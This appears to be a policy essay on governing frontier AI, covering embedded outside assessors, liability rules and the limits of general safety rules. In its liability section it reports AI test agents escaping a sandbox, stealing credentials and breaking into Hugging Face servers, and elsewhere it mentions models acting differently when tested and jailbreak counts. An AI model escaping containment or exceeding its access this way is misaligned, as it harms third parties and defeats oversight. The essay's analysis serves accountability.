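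A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their tasks and terms differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception.

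| | Anthropic's terms for METR (October) | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | Narrower, and set separately for each assessor |
| Choice of people | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the four organizations and must approve each Transluce employee |
| Payment | METR lives on donations | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
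| Redaction | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but decides what falls into agreed categories of sensitive information | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Limits on publication | METR publishes its results after redaction | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Disclosure of limits | METR may say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | Apollo and Transluce may explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

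Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the employee could hardly report a danger quietly.

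Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that lets Apollo publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction protects OpenAI against rumors, and Apollo may disclose that the company declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the program but judged that it fell short of the September promise. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

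The lack of standards is a good argument for a general rule. A law could entitle the assessor to examine models in internal use, read safety records and speak privately with any employee. The assessor would then publish a list of what it requested and what the company refused. Transluce already plans to publish such a list, which would let outsiders check compliance without seeing the company's secrets.

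### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the assessor

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot send them away. In September, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The post also quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

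METR relies on donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, and it cannot do its work without that access. A company that dislikes a report could therefore punish METR by withdrawing access.

Other assessors have closer commercial ties to the companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, the largest customer for its programming tool Claude Code, to assess its models. Anthropic said when announcing this that pooled or government money would be better but was not yet available. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may improve safety, but a law should not count it as an independent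 assessment because it is closer to consulting.

Auditors' reports can depend heavily on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 percent. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

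The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the changes in payment or the repeat measurements. Repeating a pollution reading is also easier than repeating an assessment of a developer's safety practices. But the result makes it hard to defend a system in which the developer chooses and pays its own auditor.

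AI assessors cannot yet be assigned at random because too few are experienced. One organization, METR, has worked with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A law could start by requiring each large developer to pay into a common fund, from which a public body would pay the assessors. Each developer could choose its assessor from a list of qualified organizations but would have to keep that assessor for, say, three years.

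Dismissing an assessor needs its own rule. When an American listed company changes its financial auditor, it must tell investors within four business days and describe any serious disagreements. A rule could require an AI developer that dismissed an assessor early to give the public the same explanation, and the regulator could require the developer to admit a replacement within a month. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

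### What a company may redact

When an assessor has deeper access to a company, readers can end up seeing less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely states METR's overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the information could speed up other developers. Redactions mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

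Anthropic's reason may be sound, since publishing a method that speeds up AI research could make the race between developers more dangerous. But readers then have to trust METR's judgment without being able to examine it. A law could give the regulator the complete report and let it decide disputes about redactions. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is useful, but the committee belongs to the organization under assessment.

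Companies also fear that assessors will leak secrets or lose them to thieves. The attacks on METR show that assessors are targets, so they need strong security of their own. Technology can reduce the exposure in some tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organization AVERI tested Google's Gemini without either side seeing the other's secrets:

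1. AVERI and Google both approved the software for the test, and the hardware confirmed that only this software was running.
2. AVERI's encrypted questions and Gemini's weights entered a sealed part of Google's computers.
3. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

Google never saw the test questions, so it could not train a model to pass. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned little about Gemini itself. The method also works better for questioning a model than for examining a company's procedures, which requires assessors to read documents and talk to people.

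### Qualifications for assessors

The White House accord obliges its signatories to hire an external auditor or evaluator but sets no qualifications. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves independence and conflicts of interest undefined. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the auditing firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules, partly so that careless auditors cannot undercut careful ones.

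Both firms could gain from the rules they recommend. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, and a law requiring accreditation would bring it customers and might shut out a small research group with better technical skills. Eucken would have recognized the danger of a closed market. But the criticism is correct on the facts, and a legislature can set requirements without protecting established firms. It could publish criteria for expertise, security and freedom from conflicts of interest, and admit any organization that met them. Assessors could not hold shares in the developer, sell it other services or review safeguards they had helped design.

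### Requiring access without fixing the tests

Every large developer can have the same duty to admit assessors, but the tests will soon need to change. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, noted that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes. If a statute listed today's tests, they might miss this effect, and developers would train their models to pass them.

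Assessors therefore need the freedom to choose their own questions. Otherwise they may achieve as little as the chemical industry's certifiers did. METR has better terms for its study of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets the priorities within it.

A general rule could also let the assessor select the run. It might allow an assessor to examine any model the developer has used internally for more than 30 days, without specifying whether to ask about chemistry, hacking or deception. The developer would have to respond to the assessor's findings in writing within a fixed time. It would not need the assessor's approval to release the model, because requiring approval would mean that someone had to decide how much risk is acceptable.

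## How much can liability do in place of detailed rules?

Liability can replace many detailed rules where an accident has an identifiable victim and a provable cause, and the developer can afford to pay the damages. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Eucken counted liability among the conditions for a competitive economy, on the principle that whoever takes the gain should also bear the loss.

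A general liability rule can be very short. A legislature might write that developers must pay for the damage their models cause to others. That rule names no company, prescribes no test and would still apply if the technology changed completely. Officials do not need to know which safeguard is best, because a developer that expects a safeguard to save it $30 million in claims will pay up to that amount for it and will look for a cheaper one that works as well.

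Some of this law already exists. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, says that "No law has an AI exemption." Courts can apply ordinary law on negligence, hacking and consumer deception to AI companies without a special statute.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, an injured person has to show that the developer took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

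The choice between strict liability and negligence affects whether a company releases a model at all. Suppose a wealthy developer expects a profit of $300 million from a model. Even with every reasonable precaution, the model has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $500 million. The developer would withhold the model under strict liability but release it under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care then owes nothing and outsiders bear the remaining risk.

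Strict liability also means courts don't have to decide how much testing is reasonable for a frontier model, which even experts cannot yet determine. But it can discourage useful work. If the model in the example also brought $400 million of benefits to people who never paid for it, perhaps through medical research, releasing it would be worthwhile for society. The developer would still hold the model back, because the developer would bear all the losses and collect only part of the gains.

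Under American law, liability depends mostly on negligence. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this law falls short because victims have to prove negligence and courts can award only limited punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. He favors strict liability for AI harms.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State Pennsylvania (2026). The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that they used a previously unknown security flaw to reach the internet, moved into other parts of OpenAI's network and stole login credentials. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face,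 a platform where developers share open AI models.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved about 700 agents (Rijo 2026, *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face reported it.

On September 29 a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's laws on hacking and unfair competition. LASST sued on its own behalf (Duball mistakenly called the case a class action), arguing that it had diverted staff and money to respond to the incident. It wants a court order against further unauthorized access (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST blames OpenAI for disabling the agents' safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve in the intended way.

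The case may test a California law in force since January 2026. A company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes this law and OpenAI's reply that the suit is "completely without merit". The law removes this one defense without creating strict liability, and the plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

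California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a second suit on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

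If the state can prove that OpenAI missed such signs, negligence will be fairly easy to show. Proving it would be much harder if OpenAI had watched the test closely and the agents had still found a flaw nobody knew about. Under strict liability, this difference would not matter.

Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is too little to change its behavior. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading safety statement, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

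### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes what happens when the party that causes an accident cannot fully pay for the harm. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Similarly, a firm with assets *A* that may cause harm *H* can lose only the smaller of the two. If a safeguard lowers the probability of an accident by *d*, society gains *d* × *H* on average, but under strict liability a firm with assets smaller than the harm gains only *d* × *A*.

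Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. It prevents an expected $500 million of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. The table shows how much it reduces the developer's expected liability payments.

| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does the developer buy the safeguard? |
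|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| $6 billion | $60 million | $120 million | Only under negligence |
| $20 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Yes |

The savings under negligence are twice as large because a developer with the safeguard owes nothing if the court considers the safeguard part of reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay if the remaining 1 percent risk came true. Shavell therefore found that negligence works better when firms have too few assets to cover the harm they cause.

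This advantage is uncertain for AI. Under negligence, the court has to know that the safeguard exists and that a careful company would have used it. A developer that expects the court to miss either fact has no reason to buy the safeguard. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that negligence can produce less care than strict liability under more realistic assumptions.

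The largest technology companies could pay for a very serious accident. But much of an AI developer's market value comes from profits that investors expect in the future. Those expectations would collapse after a catastrophe, so the company would lose much of its value just when it had to compensate victims. No amount of money would be enough for the worst cases that developers themselves describe, in which most of the victims would be dead.

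### Insurance, capital and punitive damages

Firms with too few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the developer with $2 billion bought cover for the whole $50 billion, 96 percent of its premium would pay for losses it would never have borne.

A law could make insurance compulsory. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $1 billion a year without the safeguard and $500 million with it. The developer would spend $100 million on the safeguard to save $500 million on the premium. It would also have to consider whether the model earned enough to justify the premium, so the insurance would discourage projects too dangerous to be worthwhile.

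But this works only if the insurer can see the safeguard. Shavell shows that compulsory insurance can otherwise make companies less careful, because a fully insured company pays the same premium whether it is careful or not and no longer has its own assets at risk. An insurer of AI developers would therefore need much the same access as outside assessors.

Insurers are also reluctant to cover large AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude generative AI claims from general business policies. Specialist insurers sell cover for faulty AI systems, usually with limits of tens of millions of dollars. In November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for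 Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

Compulsory cover could start at whatever amount insurers were willing to sell. If the $2 billion developer had to buy $5 billion of cover, the safeguard would save it and its insurer about $70 million in expected payments. That is far more than $20 million but still less than the safeguard costs. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* explains that Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. Someone would have to measure those capabilities first, so his plan depends on the testing that liability might seem to replace.

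A minimum capital requirement is simpler. In the example, a developer with at least $10 billion would have enough at stake to buy the safeguard under strict liability, but every smaller developer would have to leave the market, however careful it was. Shavell objects that such a requirement shuts out firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause. He imagines a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude an owner who was ready to pay the $100,000. Eucken would have objected for the same reason. Compulsory insurance excludes fewer firms because a newcomer needs only enough money for the premium.

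Courts could also hold a company's owners and directors liable. Shavell discusses making parent companies and shareholders liable, which helps if they have money of their own and can control the risk. Eucken wanted similar liability for directors and controlling shareholders. Both LASST and California have sued the OpenAI Foundation as well as the company that develops the models.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in disaster. Since nobody could collect damages after a true catastrophe, the company would pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

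Suppose experts expect one $50 billion catastrophe for every hundred $10 million accidents of a certain kind. A developer with $2 billion would leave $48 billion of the catastrophe's damage unpaid. If that shortfall were instead divided equally among the hundred smaller accidents, the developer would owe an extra $480 million for each one. It could pay that amount, and would have to take the whole risk into account when deciding how careful to be.

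The calculation depends heavily on a guess about how often such accidents would lead to catastrophe. If experts expected a catastrophe only once in 10,000 accidents, the extra payment would fall to $4.8 million. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. For a $10 million accident, that would allow about $90 million in punitive damages.

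Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. A developer could block its agents from the kinds of websites where attacks lead to lawsuits, without addressing why the agents attack. Weil accepts this objection in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would therefore make the payment depend on how much efforts to prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one, but a court would struggle to estimate this too.

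In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil names two dangers his plan does not address. Some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. A laboratory that speeds up may also push its rivals to take more risks, but a court could not sensibly make it pay for the rivals' accidents.

Weil's plan also gives companies a reason to hide accidents, since a report might help a plaintiff claim hundreds of millions of dollars. Lawmakers who adopted the plan would need to keep mandatory incident reporting and punish concealment severely.

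Shavell also considered direct safety regulation, which works even when a firm has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, because the firm must take the required steps before it can begin. Its value depends on how well the regulator chooses those steps, and regulation alone does not make a compliant firm pay for the harm that remains. Developers of the most dangerous models therefore need safety duties in addition to liability. For smaller harms, regulators can rely more on liability alone.

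### Proving the cause

Hugging Face could trace the break-in to OpenAI, but other victims will find the cause much harder to prove. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen, anyone who falls ill has to show that the outbreak came from that criminal and that the chatbot's help made a difference. The developer holds the record of the conversation, and it can argue that the criminal would have found the same instructions in a library or that the criminal alone is to blame.

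Liability faces a different problem when small losses are spread over many people. If a faulty model costs ten million users $30 each, the total damage is $300 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $30. A class action can combine the claims, unless the company's terms of use require each user to go to private arbitration alone. Such a clause is a modern example of the one-sided standard terms that worried Großmann-Doerth.

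Government lawyers can bring cases that individuals would not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in October 2026, with long identical passages. These suits concern harm to consumers, especially children, rather than catastrophic risks.

Open models raise the question of who should pay for harm after someone else has altered them. Suppose a company publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, a stranger removes the refusals, and a criminal uses the altered copy to attack a hospital. The stranger may be anonymous, and the criminal may have no money. If the developer always had to pay, companies might stop publishing capable models, which would hurt small firms that build on them. But a developer that never had to pay could release a dangerous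 model with safeguards it knew people would remove within a day.

A reasonable middle course would make the developer liable for dangerous abilities that the model already had and that a cheap, foreseeable change could expose. Anyone who added a new ability would be liable for it. Courts would need to know what the model could do when it was released, so the developer's published test results would become important evidence.

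### The law in Europe and in Congress

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive deals with some of these problems. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for death, injury, property damage and lost data if a defect caused them. Victims do not have to prove fault. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or its link to the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

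The directive still leaves gaps. A victim has to prove that the product was defective, and manufacturers can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could be a useful defense for AI developers, who often cannot explain why a model did something. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer. Only individuals can claim, and only for products on the market, so the directive would have done little for a company like Hugging Face after an attack by experimental models.

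In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over a developer's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the national laws of the 27 member states.

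US senators have proposed changing AI liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue over defective designs and missing warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain information about those tools. Congress has passed neither bill.

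### Do courts also decide case by case?

Critics can object that "reasonable care" only moves discretion from officials to judges. A developer learns what the phrase requires when a court rules on one company's conduct after an accident. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws applied to harm from chatbots. A company that cannot predict its liability is in much the same position as Eucken's manufacturer, who could not predict next year's tariff.

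Unlike the officials who restricted models in June 2026, however, a judge has to hear both sides, give public reasons and follow earlier decisions, and the losing side can appeal. When a court rules against one developer, the others also learn what to expect. But these advantages disappear when companies settle, because a confidential settlement sets no precedent and the parties bargain over its terms.

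Plaintiffs and prosecutors also choose whom to sue. OpenAI said California's suit singled it out even though other large developers faced similar problems. That objection is fair if the state ignores comparable incidents at other developers, but it is not a defense of what OpenAI did.

Strict liability reduces the problem because the court only has to decide what happened, who caused it and how much it cost. Clear statutes also reduce it. If the law requires developers to monitor agents during tests, a court can treat a failure to monitor as evidence of negligence without having to invent the duty afterwards.

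The objection is much stronger when plaintiffs ask a court to stop a company's work. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The practices they call unlawful include developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They cite the companies' own warnings as evidence, such as the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go very badly.

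Their argument accounts for the judgment-proof problem. If nobody could pay for a catastrophe, a promise of compensation is worthless and only prevention helps. But California's unfair competition law, on which they rely, forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and contains no test for when an AI model is too dangerous to build, so the judge would have to create one. An order would also bind only the companies in the case, while Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign developer could continue developing their models.

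Even a narrower order, such as the one California wants on how OpenAI tests its models, would give a judge some control over the company's methods. The judge might have to supervise those tests for years, with less technical knowledge than a specialized regulator. Damages would instead leave OpenAI to work out how to prevent the next break-in.

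## Which safety duties resist general rules?

Lawmakers cannot yet write a good general rule on how dangerous a model may be, how strong its safeguards must be, how a developer should show that the model is aligned (reliably acts as its developer intends), or when the developer must stop. General rules can partly cover three other duties: deciding which models the law covers, controlling how a company uses a model before release, and protecting model weights.

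### When a rule is worth its cost

A court that applies negligence law decides after an accident what the developer should have done. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is an economic analysis of when lawmakers should decide such things beforehand. A rule, such as a speed limit, tells people before they act what they must do. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, gets its content afterwards, when a judge applies it to what somebody did. (A standard in this sense has nothing to do with the technical standards that European bodies write.)

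Rules and standards can both be general in Eucken's sense, since a standard such as a duty of reasonable care also applies to every firm without naming any. But a standard does badly on the first condition of the five-part test, because a developer cannot tell from the statute what it will have to do.

A rule usually costs more to create, because officials have to study the problem before they write. A standard usually costs more to use. Everyone who wants to obey it has to work out what it means, and a court has to do so again. Kaplow's argument about these costs fits into one line. A rule is cheaper than a standard if

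n × L × (s − r) > F

Here *n* is the number of cases a year, *L* is the number of years before the rule is outdated, *s* and *r* are the costs of handling one case under a standard and under a rule, and *F* is the extra cost of writing the rule. Speed limits easily pass this test because drivers make millions of trips a day and a limit can last for decades.

Frontier AI has few cases and a short *L*. Suppose eight developers each release three models a year, or 24 cases. Under a standard, lawyers, assessors and officials would spend $400,000 per model deciding whether the developer's tests were adequate. Under a detailed testing rule they would spend $100,000, but the rule would cost an extra $10 million to write. The rule would save $7.2 million a year, so it would pay for itself in about 17 months. If new methods made it outdated after one year, the public would lose $2.8 million.

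The formula leaves out accidents. Kaplow also pointed out that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires. Suppose a clear rule lowered the chance that a release causes a $50 billion catastrophe by one in 100,000. That would be worth another $500,000 per model, and the rule would pay for itself in little more than six months. But if the rule required developers to use a test that missed the danger, and so raised the chance by the same amount, it would lose $200,000 per model, even before counting the cost of writing it. High stakes therefore favor a rule only where lawmakers know which precautions work.

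### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view of frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*. They recommend that lawmakers begin with broad principles, such as a duty to keep risk at an acceptable level, and write more specific rules as good practice emerges. Applying this to nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023, they think the law can already be quite specific about what companies must report. They would make duties on securing model weights moderately specific, and keep duties on capability thresholds, model evaluations and safeguards against misuse abstract for now. Even so, they would let legislation be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments.

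Schuett and colleagues' questions for lawmakers include how well anyone understands the risk and whether it is clear what would reduce it. Frontier AI risks are poorly understood and it is unclear what would reduce them, which favors principles. They also ask how far the companies' interests match the public's. This favors rules, because a developer gains by reading a vague principle leniently. Schuett and colleagues therefore propose close supervision, perhaps with some officials working permanently in the developers' offices. Their approach depends heavily on this supervision, because without it a duty to keep risk "acceptable" would do little more than the vague company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded so poorly.

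Laws can become less specific over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed requirements and began moving toward principles in the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Those regulators also started out knowing more than the industry, whereas most expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies.

Each of the seven difficult duties fails at least one condition of the five-part test:

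| Duty | Conditions it fails | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which models the law covers | Equal treatment, durability | Developers need less and less training computation for the same ability |
| Keep abilities below a dangerous level | Advance statement, outside check, durability | The danger depends on who might use the model and what else they can get |
| Provide adequate safeguards | Advance statement, outside check | Nobody knows how many weaknesses remain |
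| Show that a model is aligned | Advance statement, outside check | No test is reliable enough |
| Control internal use | Outside check | Nothing visible happens when such use begins |
| Secure model weights | Outside check, durability, free choice of method | The right controls depend on each company's systems and on the attackers |
| Stop when the risk is too high | Advance statement, outside check | The decision depends on most of the judgments above |

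### Which models the law covers

A compute threshold has the predictability of a good general rule, because a developer can calculate in advance whether it applies, but training computation is only a proxy for danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing thresholds and finds that they all count training computation but not inference, the computation a model uses when it answers. A developer can therefore train a smaller model and let it reason for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. In the paper's illustration, an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might then need only 10²⁴, which would put the model below both the European and the American thresholds.

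Developers have other ways to stay below a threshold. They can fine-tune a smaller model (train it further on selected material), reuse and enlarge parts of existing models, or train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computation of the original training. The paper also quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

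Even a developer that avoids these techniques benefits from general progress in training methods. Suppose this progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The company that reaches it today has to publish a framework and report incidents, while a company that reaches it three years later has neither duty. The threshold then also fails on equal treatment, because it imposes different duties on two firms whose models are equally dangerous.

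As computation gets cheaper, the threshold may cover more and more harmless models. Raising it would exempt them, but also more of the dangerous ones. Lowering it would cover more of both, so no single number can correct both errors. The FRONTIER Act allows an official only to raise its thresholds, which addresses only the coverage of harmless models.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by attaching duties to the developer as well as the model. The law could require a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI to test each new general-purpose model, including those trained with little computation. That would cover most attempts to replace training with inference. It would still miss a small newcomer that built something dangerous cheaply, so the law also needs to let a regulator designate models below the threshold on published criteria, as the European Commission can.

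### What counts as a dangerous ability

Suppose a law banned the release of any model that made laypeople at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed at a key step toward a biological weapon. To apply it, testers might ask 200 volunteers to attempt a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Half could use the model and half only the internet. If 12 of the 100 volunteers with the model succeeded and 5 of the 100 without it, the model would have added 7 points and the developer could release it.

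But with groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 15 points. Testers would need about 650 people in each group to narrow the range to 3 points either way, and would have to repeat the study for each new model. The choice of 10 points would also be hard to defend, because the danger that 10 points adds can change while the model stays the same. It depends on how many people want such a weapon, how difficult the remaining steps are, and whether other models offer the same help.

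The result also depends on the testers' skill. A model may fail a task when asked plainly but succeed with better instructions, extra software or some further training. Schuett and colleagues call bringing out such hidden abilities elicitation, and in 2024 they described the testing of frontier models as more art than science. The best methods can differ from model to model, so a developer's own staff usually know best how to bring out their model's abilities. When a model fails a test, testers learn only that it failed under the methods they used. A company that wanted its model to appear safe could therefore try less hard to bring out its dangerous abilities.

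An outside assessor with enough access can notice when a developer has put too little effort into a test, but has to judge how much would have been enough. A rule can require each developer to commit to a measurable danger level before testing starts and to publish the result with its margin of error, but it cannot yet specify what that level should be for every developer.

### Whether safeguards are adequate

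A developer whose model has dangerous abilities may still release it with safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one attempt to measure how strong such safeguards are. Anthropic already had a program that paid outsiders who found jailbreaks. In February 2026 it promised to build, by January 1, 2027, an internal method that would find at least as much as the program's hundreds of participants combined. It built an automated system and compared it with the programs it had run on its biological weapons filters between April 20 and September 11. Anthropic says it completed the goal on October 6.

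The promise had a date and a measurable target and left the method open. But Anthropic chose the target, made the comparison and decided that it had succeeded. The target also measured how well the company searches for weaknesses, while the public needs to know how many weaknesses remain.

The same comparison could help answer that question. Suppose the internal system finds 40 jailbreaks and the outsiders find 30, so the system is ahead, as promised. If 20 are on both lists, the outsiders found half of the jailbreaks the system found. If they also found about half of all jailbreaks, there are about 60 in total, and both lists miss about ten. If only six are on both lists, the same reasoning gives a total of 200, of which 136 are still unknown. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate tends to be too low if some jailbreaks are so hard to find that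 both sides miss them, so it cannot prove that a filter is safe. A law could still require developers to publish the overlap, which would be more informative than reporting only which side found more.

A legal minimum would be harder to set. Inspectors could verify that a filter had withstood 1,000 hours of attack by independent testers, but passing that test would not rule out later failures. Fable 5's testers spent longer than that before its launch, and a new jailbreak still turned up soon afterwards. The protection needed also depends on the attacker. A filter that defeats a curious student may not stop a state with a large team of specialists, as Anthropic recognized when it set its goal.

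Laws that prescribe a particular safeguard would soon be outdated. Schuett and colleagues observe that developers long relied on human feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but that later research suggested changing how a model internally represents harmful behavior might work better. They would let standards bodies set an objective, such as a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and let developers choose the technique.

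### Whether a model is aligned

Alignment is harder to test than ability because testers are looking for misbehavior they hope never occurs. If a model does nothing wrong in *N* independent test runs, testers can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3/*N* of such runs. If all 122 runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July test had been clean, the true rate of misbehavior could still have been as high as 2.5 percent.

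A developer whose agents carry out ten million tasks a day needs a much better guarantee. If the agents did something harmful in one task in a million, they would commit ten harmful acts a day. Testers would need about three million clean runs to rule out a rate that high, and the runs would have to resemble real work. Models may also act differently when they recognize a test.

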